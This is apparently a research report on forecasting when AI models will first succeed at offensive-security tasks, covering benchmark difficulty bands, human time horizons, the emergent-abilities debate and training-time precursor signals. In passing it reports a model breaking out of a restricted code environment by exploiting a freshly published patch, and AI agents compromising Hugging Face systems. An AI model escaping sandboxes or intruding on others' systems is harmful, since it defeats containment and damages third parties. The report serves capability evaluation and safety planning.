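Solve rates also fall as difficulty rises in other sets of puzzles. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every "very easy" puzzle, but only a little over 40% and 25% of the "difficult" ones, respectively. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 solved less than 50% of the medium puzzles and less than 10% of the difficult ones. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the best combinations of model and scaffold solved half of the medium challenges.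 On hard challenges, half of the combinations solved one and the rest solved none.

The same levels also seem to be difficult for models from different developers. AISI found that, on its short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, both overall and at each of the four levels. This is some evidence that models share an order of difficulty, at least for broad levels. Without a shared order, one model's first success would be a poor guide to what the next model could do.

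The order is less dependable for individual tasks. In *AIRTBench*, three models each solved the 1,296.5-hour challenge in 10% of their attempts. Models can also have different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Claude 4 Sonnet on difficult puzzles in general but solved 72.7% of the puzzles about attacking compiled programs, compared with Claude's 63.6%. Those percentages match 8 and 7 out of 11, however, so the difference may be a single puzzle.

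The time a task takes humans is an even poorer guide to how long it will take a model. In a June 2025 contest between technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th, Anthropic reported. The human teams overtook it by continuing to work on puzzles they had not solved at first.

### Where Hard was no harder than Easy

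The clearest exception comes from FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The last column below shows how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose between the two models.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds |
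|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | about 10 times |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | about 2.4 times |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | about 3.1 times |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | none |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, but better on Hard than on Medium.

Chance could account for the reversals. Irregular's comparison gives percentages but not the number of challenges in each band. Even with 100 challenges in each band, a gap of nine points or more would appear about 18% of the time if Medium and Hard challenges were equally difficult for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to explain, because its success rate didn't fall at all from Easy to Hard. If the bands had been well ordered for that model, it should have succeeded on very few Hard challenges, given its success rate of only 14% on Easy ones.

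A second problem is that a single ability score doesn't describe the change in odds well. In the item response formula, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task with the same slope. Here the odds rose about four times as much on Easy challenges as on Medium ones. This may be because the bands are mixed. If the Medium band contains some challenges that are easy for models and many that are nearly impossible, even a large gain in ability will raise its average success rate only a little.

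These results are stronger evidence against Irregular's predictions than against human solve times. Nobody has timed people on these challenges, and people might also find some of the Hard ones easier than the Easy ones. Irregular accepts that the predicted score for any one challenge can be wrong and recommends judging models on the whole set.

Irregular also points out that difficulty changes over time, as researchers publish flaws and companies repair them. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to break out of a restricted environment for running code. Fifty-five minutes before the test began, the developers had added a repair to the product's public source code but had not yet released it to users. This gave the model a clue that would not have been available an hour earlier. The model found the repair, inferred that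 it might concern a security flaw, and completed the challenge five hours after the repair appeared.

Scores from different dates are therefore difficult to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in that earlier assessment and 15% of a larger set in the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score with GPT-6 Astra's later one would overstate the progress between the two models. Irregular advises against comparing runs from different months even on the same challenges, because some may have become easier in the meantime.

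### What this does to a forecast of the next rung

GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving about one in six Hard challenges while 86% of Easy ones remained unsolved. A forecaster who had results only for this model and trusted the order of the bands would have inferred from the Easy results that success on Hard challenges was a long way off. A company whose product was in the Hard band would have had no warning from the two bands below it.

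The forecaster would also have been wrong to wait for success in one difficulty band to become routine before expecting progress in the next. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Hard challenges more than doubled while most Medium ones remained unsolved. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that, on its older private tasks, the best models improved steadily at the easy and medium levels over 18 months, but the most notable change was at the hard level.

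The order did hold at the top of the FrontierCyber scale, where neither model solved an Elite challenge. The strength of this evidence depends on how many Elite challenges there were. GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on Hard challenges. If Elite challenges had been no harder for it, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing seven in a row, so even a set that small would be good evidence that they were harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had only a 17% success rate on Hard challenges, so it would take 17 failures to support the same conclusion.

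A forecaster can therefore use the broad distinction between Elite challenges and the rest, and can compare total scores for models tested at the same time. The order of the three lower bands is too weak to predict which will be solved next. The fact that the top band is still unsolved also doesn't show how long it will stay that way. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

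The distance between difficulty levels matters as much as their order when forecasting dates. Labels such as Medium and Hard don't give that distance, but human completion times do. An eight-hour task is three doublings away from a one-hour task, and a forecaster can combine that distance with a doubling time to estimate a date. This is a large advantage if the completion times are accurate.

### How accurate the human times are

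AISI's human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Its short suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and AISI has timed only a few people on those six. AISI warns that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, and that a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower its time-horizon estimates.

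If every estimate of task time were twice too long, every model's horizon would be twice too long as well, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend changes if the errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose the best models' horizon appears to rise from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour tasks really take an hour but the eight-hour tasks take only four, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months. AISI uses a mixture of timings and estimates, with few timings for its longest tasks, so its trend could contain an error of this kind, although there is no evidence about whether the doubling time would look too short or too long.

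The human times in Peters's June 2025 study were even rougher. Peters acknowledged that the times relied heavily on AI help and that all of the study's longer tasks came from CTF contests. For a follow-up, Peters and a colleague planned to pay a security expert for estimates, check them against first solve times where available, and add tasks based on flaws in real software.

AISI defends human timings as more objective than the alternatives, and this seems right. Another tester can repeat a timing with different experts and check whether the result holds, which is much harder with an opinion about whether a task is Medium or Hard. Timings also don't depend on how models perform, so they can reveal differences between what models and people find hard that grades based on models' results would hide. They use the same unit for every test, and Peters adds that policymakers can understand a statement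 about a six-minute task.

The time a task takes humans still isn't the right measure of how hard it is for models, which is why AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors. But testers can fix the shortage of human timings for the longest tasks. Timing three experts on each of AISI's six longest tasks would take at least 144 hours of work if they finished in about the estimated times.

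## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A doubling time can predict when the next success will come only if ability grows at a fairly steady rate. Researchers have mostly tested this against model scale rather than time, by comparing small and large models of similar design. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities do not grow steadily. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a task that requires such an ability, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. They concluded that nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

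In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

Early failures can mislead forecasters when an ability appears suddenly. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much training computation and no major change of architecture. The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei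 and colleagues therefore did not treat this scale as fixed for a given ability, and noted that better training data might lower it.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, which falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters they wrote the loss as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

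p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer needs L correct tokens, and a mistake on one token does not affect the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

A test that gives credit only for complete answers records p^L, which stays close to zero until p is high.

The same arithmetic applies to a hacking task with many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated company network does. Assume also that each step has the same, independent chance of success and that the first failure ends the attempt.

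| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the task | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | over 99% |

A gain of nine percentage points per step turns a task that models almost always fail into one that they usually complete. In the formula, halving the loss replaces the chance of completion with its square root. A developer that halved the loss with each of six successive models could see completion rates of 0.0001%, 0.1%, 3%, 19%, 43% and 66%. Ten attempts at the task by each of the first two models would almost certainly all fail, even though each new model improved on the last by the same factor.

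Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Only four model sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so any rise between those two would have looked abrupt.

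"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. More than 92% of the claims came from two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped, the jump disappeared when the scoring took account of the probability the model gave to each option.

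Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to random. But they pointed out that many emergent abilities appeared on classification tasks, where the model only chooses a label, so errors can't multiply over a long answer.

### Where attack chains break the assumption

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but found that it gave about the right shape for arithmetic. The assumption is less safe for a network attack, where a model can often notice that a step has failed and try again. If the model can retry every failed step once, with the same chance of success, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A model that has only become better at noticing its mistakes could therefore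 appear to have suddenly become much better at hacking.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the researchers named words one at a time. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns the share of runs without any mistake had fallen below 50%. Accuracy on each turn declined as the task went on, and declined further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason in writing before answering did not, which suggests that changing the training method can remove an obstacle that increasing model size does not.

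A different problem arises when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 31 of the 32 steps and 5% of the time on the other. It completes the task in 4% of attempts. If its successor succeeds on the hard step 90% of the time, completion rises to 66%. The average success rate per step rises only from 96% to 99%, so a forecaster tracking that average would have had little warning of the jump.

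The real range may have harder steps towards the end. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in AISI's tests and never finished. That could be bad luck, or the model may have run out of tokens.

Nobody has settled whether the risk of failure stays constant during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that it does, in which case a model's 50% time horizon would work like a half-life and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion. If the risk is constant within every task but higher in some tasks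 than in others, the curve for all tasks together will look as if the risk declines.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, because they show how much success depends on the task and how much on luck. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found that, in one release of the data, the results for five leading models suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task. In a later release, whether the risk appeared to rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty for models. The table above therefore illustrates how success rates multiply, but it is a poor tool for calculating when a model will first complete a particular range.

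### Thresholds that remain under partial credit

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some jumps remain even with smoother scores, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

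Du and colleagues then measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer on the two sets of exam questions, and still found the threshold. Scores rose gradually beyond it, so in these results improvement started suddenly but models did not jump straight to mastery.

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, because small and large models with the same loss performed equally well. This could help developers, who can predict a planned model's loss fairly well, but they would still need to know the loss at which an ability appears before any model has reached it. Loss is also an unreliable guide when comparing models trained on different data. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in the abilities they showed.

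Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps under a continuous score on two multiple-choice tests. They objected that in practice the result people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. The owner of a company network wants to know whether an attacker can take it over, and a smooth curve of average steps does not answer that directly. Snell and colleagues then used fine-tuning, extra training on a chosen task, to forecast such jumps.

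Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 may have only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), scores for partly correct answers to word puzzles rose with scale and then levelled off, and did not separate easy questions from hard ones well. A hacking test that gave most of its points for routine early steps could have the same fault. Models would then seem to be approaching success long before they could complete the step that determines whether the attack works.

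### A forecast that failed at the last step

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested whether progress on intermediate steps predicts success on the whole task. Its 100 questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs need up to seven steps of reasoning. In a typical question, the model must work out someone's age from clues about university years and polite forms of speech, then find the zodiac animal for their birth year. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply for models trained with more, but even the best, OpenAI's o1, averaged only 45%.

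The researchers then broke the scores down by step. They set aside the five best models, fitted a straight line to the others' results, and used it to predict how the best models would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and wrong only for the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which small models can do. Son and colleagues therefore suggested that errors had accumulated across the steps and that no new ability had appeared.

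The researchers' explanation is plausible but incomplete. If errors built up evenly, the straight line should have become less accurate with each step, but it worked until the end and then failed. Each type of question had only 50 examples, so one answer changes a score by two percentage points. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o, one of the models they were testing, to identify the step where each answer went wrong. They expected dividing the questions into smaller steps to produce straight lines throughout, but they did not test this.

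Whichever explanation is right, a forecaster who had tracked the intermediate steps would have seen larger models getting closer to success, but would still have predicted the final score wrongly.

### Models of the same size can differ

Both sides of the debate usually compared one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size on counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups: models that had learned to handle longer sums than those in training, and models that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

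The researchers saw the same split in a language model. They reset the top layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about chance level or better. The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking did not create them. The study supports Wei and colleagues on one point, because the smallest models never learned the longer sums, whatever their seed.

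Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring argument doesn't explain the jump.

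Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When they copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one could do the task. These models are tiny and the task is simple, so the result proves little about hacking. But a company normally trains its largest model only once. If chance matters at that size too, the scale at which a first success appears depends partly on luck, and another run of the same size might have failed.

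Abilities appear more gradually in large surveys of finished models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 5,755 entries on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. Individual models could still learn suddenly, because the average across thousands of models will rise gradually if each acquires an ability at a different size.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

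Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help, because the model never received a reward to learn from.

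The researchers next rewarded the model for each check that its program passed. This partial score rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. Starting from a model trained this way, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it quickly reached nearly 100%. Partial credit had made the later success possible, but a forecaster who saw the partial score level off might have concluded that progress had stopped.

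Whether such a jump occurs may depend on the gaps in difficulty between training problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that small gaps produce steady progress, because learning to solve problems at one level makes the next level learnable. Large gaps produce long periods without progress, followed by jumps. The paper reports the same pattern in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. Outside forecasters rarely know which problems a company used in training, so they usually can't tell which pattern to expect.

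Luck also matters here. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded a model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Starting from a checkpoint in the middle stage of training, the model improved by an average of 26.8 percentage points on school mathematics problems, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. The same treatment achieved little at early checkpoints.

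Other studies find that reinforcement learning improves performance smoothly enough to forecast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines a formula that Khatri and colleagues proposed for the score R after an amount of computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average over all subjects were highly reliable up to twice the computation used to fit the curve. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used a similar test on runs that lasted 16,000 hours of chip time, fitting a curve to the first 8,000 hours and extending it over the rest.

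These results are consistent with the sudden jump on the puzzles, because an average over many problems can rise smoothly while the model learns each kind of problem abruptly, at a different time. A first success happens on a single task, so a good forecast of the average may still be a poor guide to when that success will occur.

### What each view predicts for a task ladder

Capturing a flag is scored all or nothing, so a first success can look sudden even if models had been completing more of the steps for months. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies a pattern for first successes on a series of tasks, each with twice as many steps as the one before. To do equally well on the next task, a model needs half the loss per step. Loss falls by the same proportion each time model size is multiplied by a given factor, so each task should require a model larger than the last by the same factor.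 Scores for partial progress should rise on every task well before a model first completes it, and a tester could use them to estimate when that will happen.

If Wei and colleagues are right, partial scores on at least some rungs would instead stay flat until models reached a threshold, and success on the lower rungs would not show where that threshold lies. The work on random seeds leads to a third forecast, that two models of the same size might reach different rungs. A forecaster should therefore give the probability that the next model will complete a rung, and expect that probability to change gradually with size.

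More attempts at the whole task will not always show whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually. Some Pythia models solved no competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. That result is compatible with steady progress that has not yet gone far enough, because a model with a 66% success rate per step would complete a 32-step task only about once in 600,000 attempts. Only a record of the individual steps can show that progress.

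On AISI's range, models were getting halfway on average before any model finished, which fits smooth improvement better than a threshold at the start. But the puzzle experiment gives a reason not to be reassured when a partial score stops rising. Testers also can't award partial credit unless they know the steps in advance. AISI knows the steps for the networks it builds, but Irregular doesn't for its challenges on real products.

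## Predicting a threshold from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

Testers who can't award partial credit need a precursor, another measurement that changes before the first success and helps predict it. Some researchers look for one in models too small to do a task, and try to predict how much larger a model must be to succeed. Others look inside a model during training and try to predict the step at which an ability will appear.

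### Fine-tuning models that still fail

A task on which every existing model scores no better than chance seems to give a forecaster nothing to work with. Snell and colleagues got round this by fine-tuning the models, which lets weaker ones succeed. Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by loss instead of size. They assumed that the score stays flat until the loss falls to a certain value, and then rises in a straight line:

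score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score without the ability, and A sets how quickly scores rise. E, the point of emergence, is the loss at which the rise begins. If every available model fails, the scores show only that E is lower than any loss reached so far.

Fine-tuning on examples of the task moves E to a higher loss, and more examples move it further. The researchers trained copies of each model on different amounts of data, D, and described the shift with a second formula:

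E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C together with A and B. To predict what would happen without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary test prompt.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the two larger ones to find the true point of emergence. On all four tests, which covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point. That tolerance is generous for large models, because by their own conversion for another family, Llama 2, lowering the loss by about 0.15 nats means going from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. However, many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1 nats.

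To test how early the method worked, Snell and colleagues withheld the most advanced of the small checkpoints. They could predict emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful one on the exam questions, 3.9 times less on mathematics, 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense. The mathematics figure is less secure because a prediction from somewhat stronger checkpoints fell outside the error tolerance, although the next one was within it. A forecaster with only one of these predictions could not have known whether it was accurate.

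A lead of about four times is smaller than the gaps between some models, such as the eightfold gap between GPT-3 and PaLM. Forecasts can reach much further once a task is past the point of emergence. Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI prediction that spanned a factor of 1,000.

These tests also used existing results, and the researchers compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks. They made one forecast about models that did not exist, using APPS, a hard programming test on which the best Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that emergence would need about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

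Applying the method to hacking would be awkward. The smallest useful training sets often contained a few hundred examples, while AISI's short suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as on a cyber range. The developer would also have to train its model to attack systems to make the forecast.

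### Predicting the step within one training run

Most work on predicting the training step at which an ability appears concerns a simple copying ability called induction. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Components called induction heads do this copying. They depend on a simpler mechanism, the previous-token head, which records the token just before each one.

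It is possible to predict roughly when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give this formula for the number of training updates needed:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each update, C is their length in tokens, and T is a constant of about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

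The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, asked whether a forecaster can also tell which of several such runs will acquire the ability first. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an invented language, varying only the random seed. Each model learned to copy at some point between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

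Howe's rule raises an alarm when a score for the previous-token head reaches 0.10. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the runs learned near-perfect copying, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to learn the ability.

A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead. Howe chose the best possible threshold for this rule in hindsight, yet in at least one run it still triggered 25 steps after copying appeared. Because correlation alone would have made the two rules look equally useful, Howe argues that researchers should always report lead time alongside correlation.

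Gradual improvement in copying before the jump was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03). A rising partial-credit score may therefore show that a model is getting closer to success without showing when it will succeed.

Howe also turned each alarm into an interval, using the forecast errors in half of the 30 runs to set a width of 300 steps for a target of 90% coverage. The intervals contained the true step in all 15 of the other runs. A forecaster who ignored the model's internals and always predicted "between 5,650 and 7,400" would also have been right every time, but that interval is 1,750 steps wide, nearly six times as wide as the one based on the precursor.

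### Runs in which the ability cannot appear

All 30 runs learned to copy, so we can't tell from them how often the alarm is false. An alarm that rang at step 4,500 of every run would have preceded all 30 successes by 1,150 to 2,900 steps and, judged on lead time alone, would have looked better than Howe's rule. It would be useless in practice because it would also ring in runs that never learned to copy.

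Measuring false alarms therefore requires negative controls, meaning runs that cannot acquire the ability. Howe made 15 such runs. Ten used models trained on a version of the language with no repeated passages, which removed any reason to learn copying. The other five used models with only one layer, which made induction impossible. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15.

The precursor did not form in the ten runs without repetition, because the next token in this language depended only on the current one and looking further back did not help predict it. Howe had expected the precursor to form in these runs and cause false alarms, so the controls were easier than intended.

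Howe then built a language meant to make the rule fail. The token before the current one helped to predict the next, so training favored previous-token heads whether or not the model could learn to copy. As Howe had predicted, the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs in which copying was impossible. Requiring both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying eliminated the false alarms in those 10 runs. The combined rule also ranked the arrival times perfectly in 10 runs that did learn to copy, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

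The combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs altogether. If those runs were typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Even a modest rate can make a large share of alarms false when the event is rare. For example, if 10 training runs in 100 will produce a dangerous ability, a rule that catches all 10 and has a 5% false-alarm rate will also go off in four or five of the other 90, so nearly a third of its alarms will be false.

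Howe's earlier experiments suggest such failures are common. They covered 466 runs of grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In one group of runs, no forecasting rule could keep false alarms below 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before they succeeded. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to detect mainly Howe's changes to the training. The rule that best controlled false alarms under the original training method lost its lead time when the method changed. Developers change their methods between models, so they could easily run into this problem.

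### Blind tests and the 84% pattern

Howe then fixed and published the rule before applying it once to new runs. The 300-step intervals contained the true step in all 10 runs on a wider model with less repetition in its training text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different invented language. The rule gave no false alarms on the six blocked runs in these tests.

But the lead of 975 steps did not stay fixed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. When Howe pooled 80 runs, the alarm had appeared at a median of 84% of the time to emergence, and half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%. Multiplying the step of the alarm by about 1.19 was therefore a better way to predict emergence than adding a fixed number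 of steps.

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate blind test. The new rule predicted that copying would arrive between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. It was right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. With only five runs, the result is also compatible with a true coverage of only 48%.

The new intervals are also much wider. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of 6,105 to 7,480. That 1,375-step range is only a little better than always predicting the full range seen in the original 30 runs. The rule is useful mainly when a developer changes the training settings and has no earlier runs to consult.

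If the same fraction held for a large model that acquired an ability on day 90 of its training, the warning would come on about day 76. Two weeks is enough time to pause a training run or tighten security around it, but far too little for a hospital to replace old software.

There is no evidence yet that the fraction holds for large models. Howe worked alone, trained the models on a single graphics card, and studied one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already explained. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism for breaking into a network. Howe kept the advance predictions in a public repository, so others can check their dates, but no independent body registered them. Howe accepts that the work does not show the method would apply to frontier models.

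### What public models can add

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other groups had trained. In Pythia, a set of open models with saved checkpoints, the previous-token head was already strong after 1.07 billion tokens, while copying was almost absent. Copying was fully present by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens. In OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was not. The next checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens, so the precursor could have appeared before copying by almost any amount up to 20 billion tokens.

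These results support the order of events but can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. Most public suites contain one run for each configuration. *Pythia* (2023) explains that 25 runs with different seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. A single run can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues could make the same ability look sudden or smooth as models grew by choosing which seed to follow.

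One exception is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released enough new runs to give ten at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size developed in very similar ways, and only two of the 50 stood out as unstable. But the checkpoints are too far apart for a test like Howe's. Induction heads form at around step 1,000, and the checkpoints come at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and every thousand after that, so runs that learned to copy several hundred steps apart could appear to have done so at the same time.

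Copying also appears unusually early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in three models with about a billion parameters, most of the components used for copying were identifiable after 0.3% to 2% of training. The abilities that worry governments come much later, often after reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that their precursors behave the same way.

Other proposed signals have had less testing. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a signal for image models that distinguished two training runs while the difference in their losses was still within ordinary noise. The lead times come from one run per condition, with thresholds set after the results were known, and the paper recommends testing more seeds before relying on them. In one case the signal came before an improvement in the model, so it doesn't reliably indicate a problem.

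### What frontier developers disclose

Developers of the strongest models have the data that outsiders lack. According to the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its judgement of risk partly on "trends observed during training". The card's results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

Worrying "early indications" during that model's training led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before outside partners. Anthropic's account of this decision gives no score or training step, so outsiders can't check how well the indications predicted the finished model.

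OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's August warning came 25 days earlier, but that is not a lead time in Howe's sense, because the warning was about what the model might already be able to do. It included no scores, interval or record of how often such warnings had been wrong. The September results included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but did not show how that score had changed during training.

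Even so, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave two reasons: the early evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which its AI agents had compromised systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. A forecast with a known error rate would have helped OpenAI decide how long to wait.

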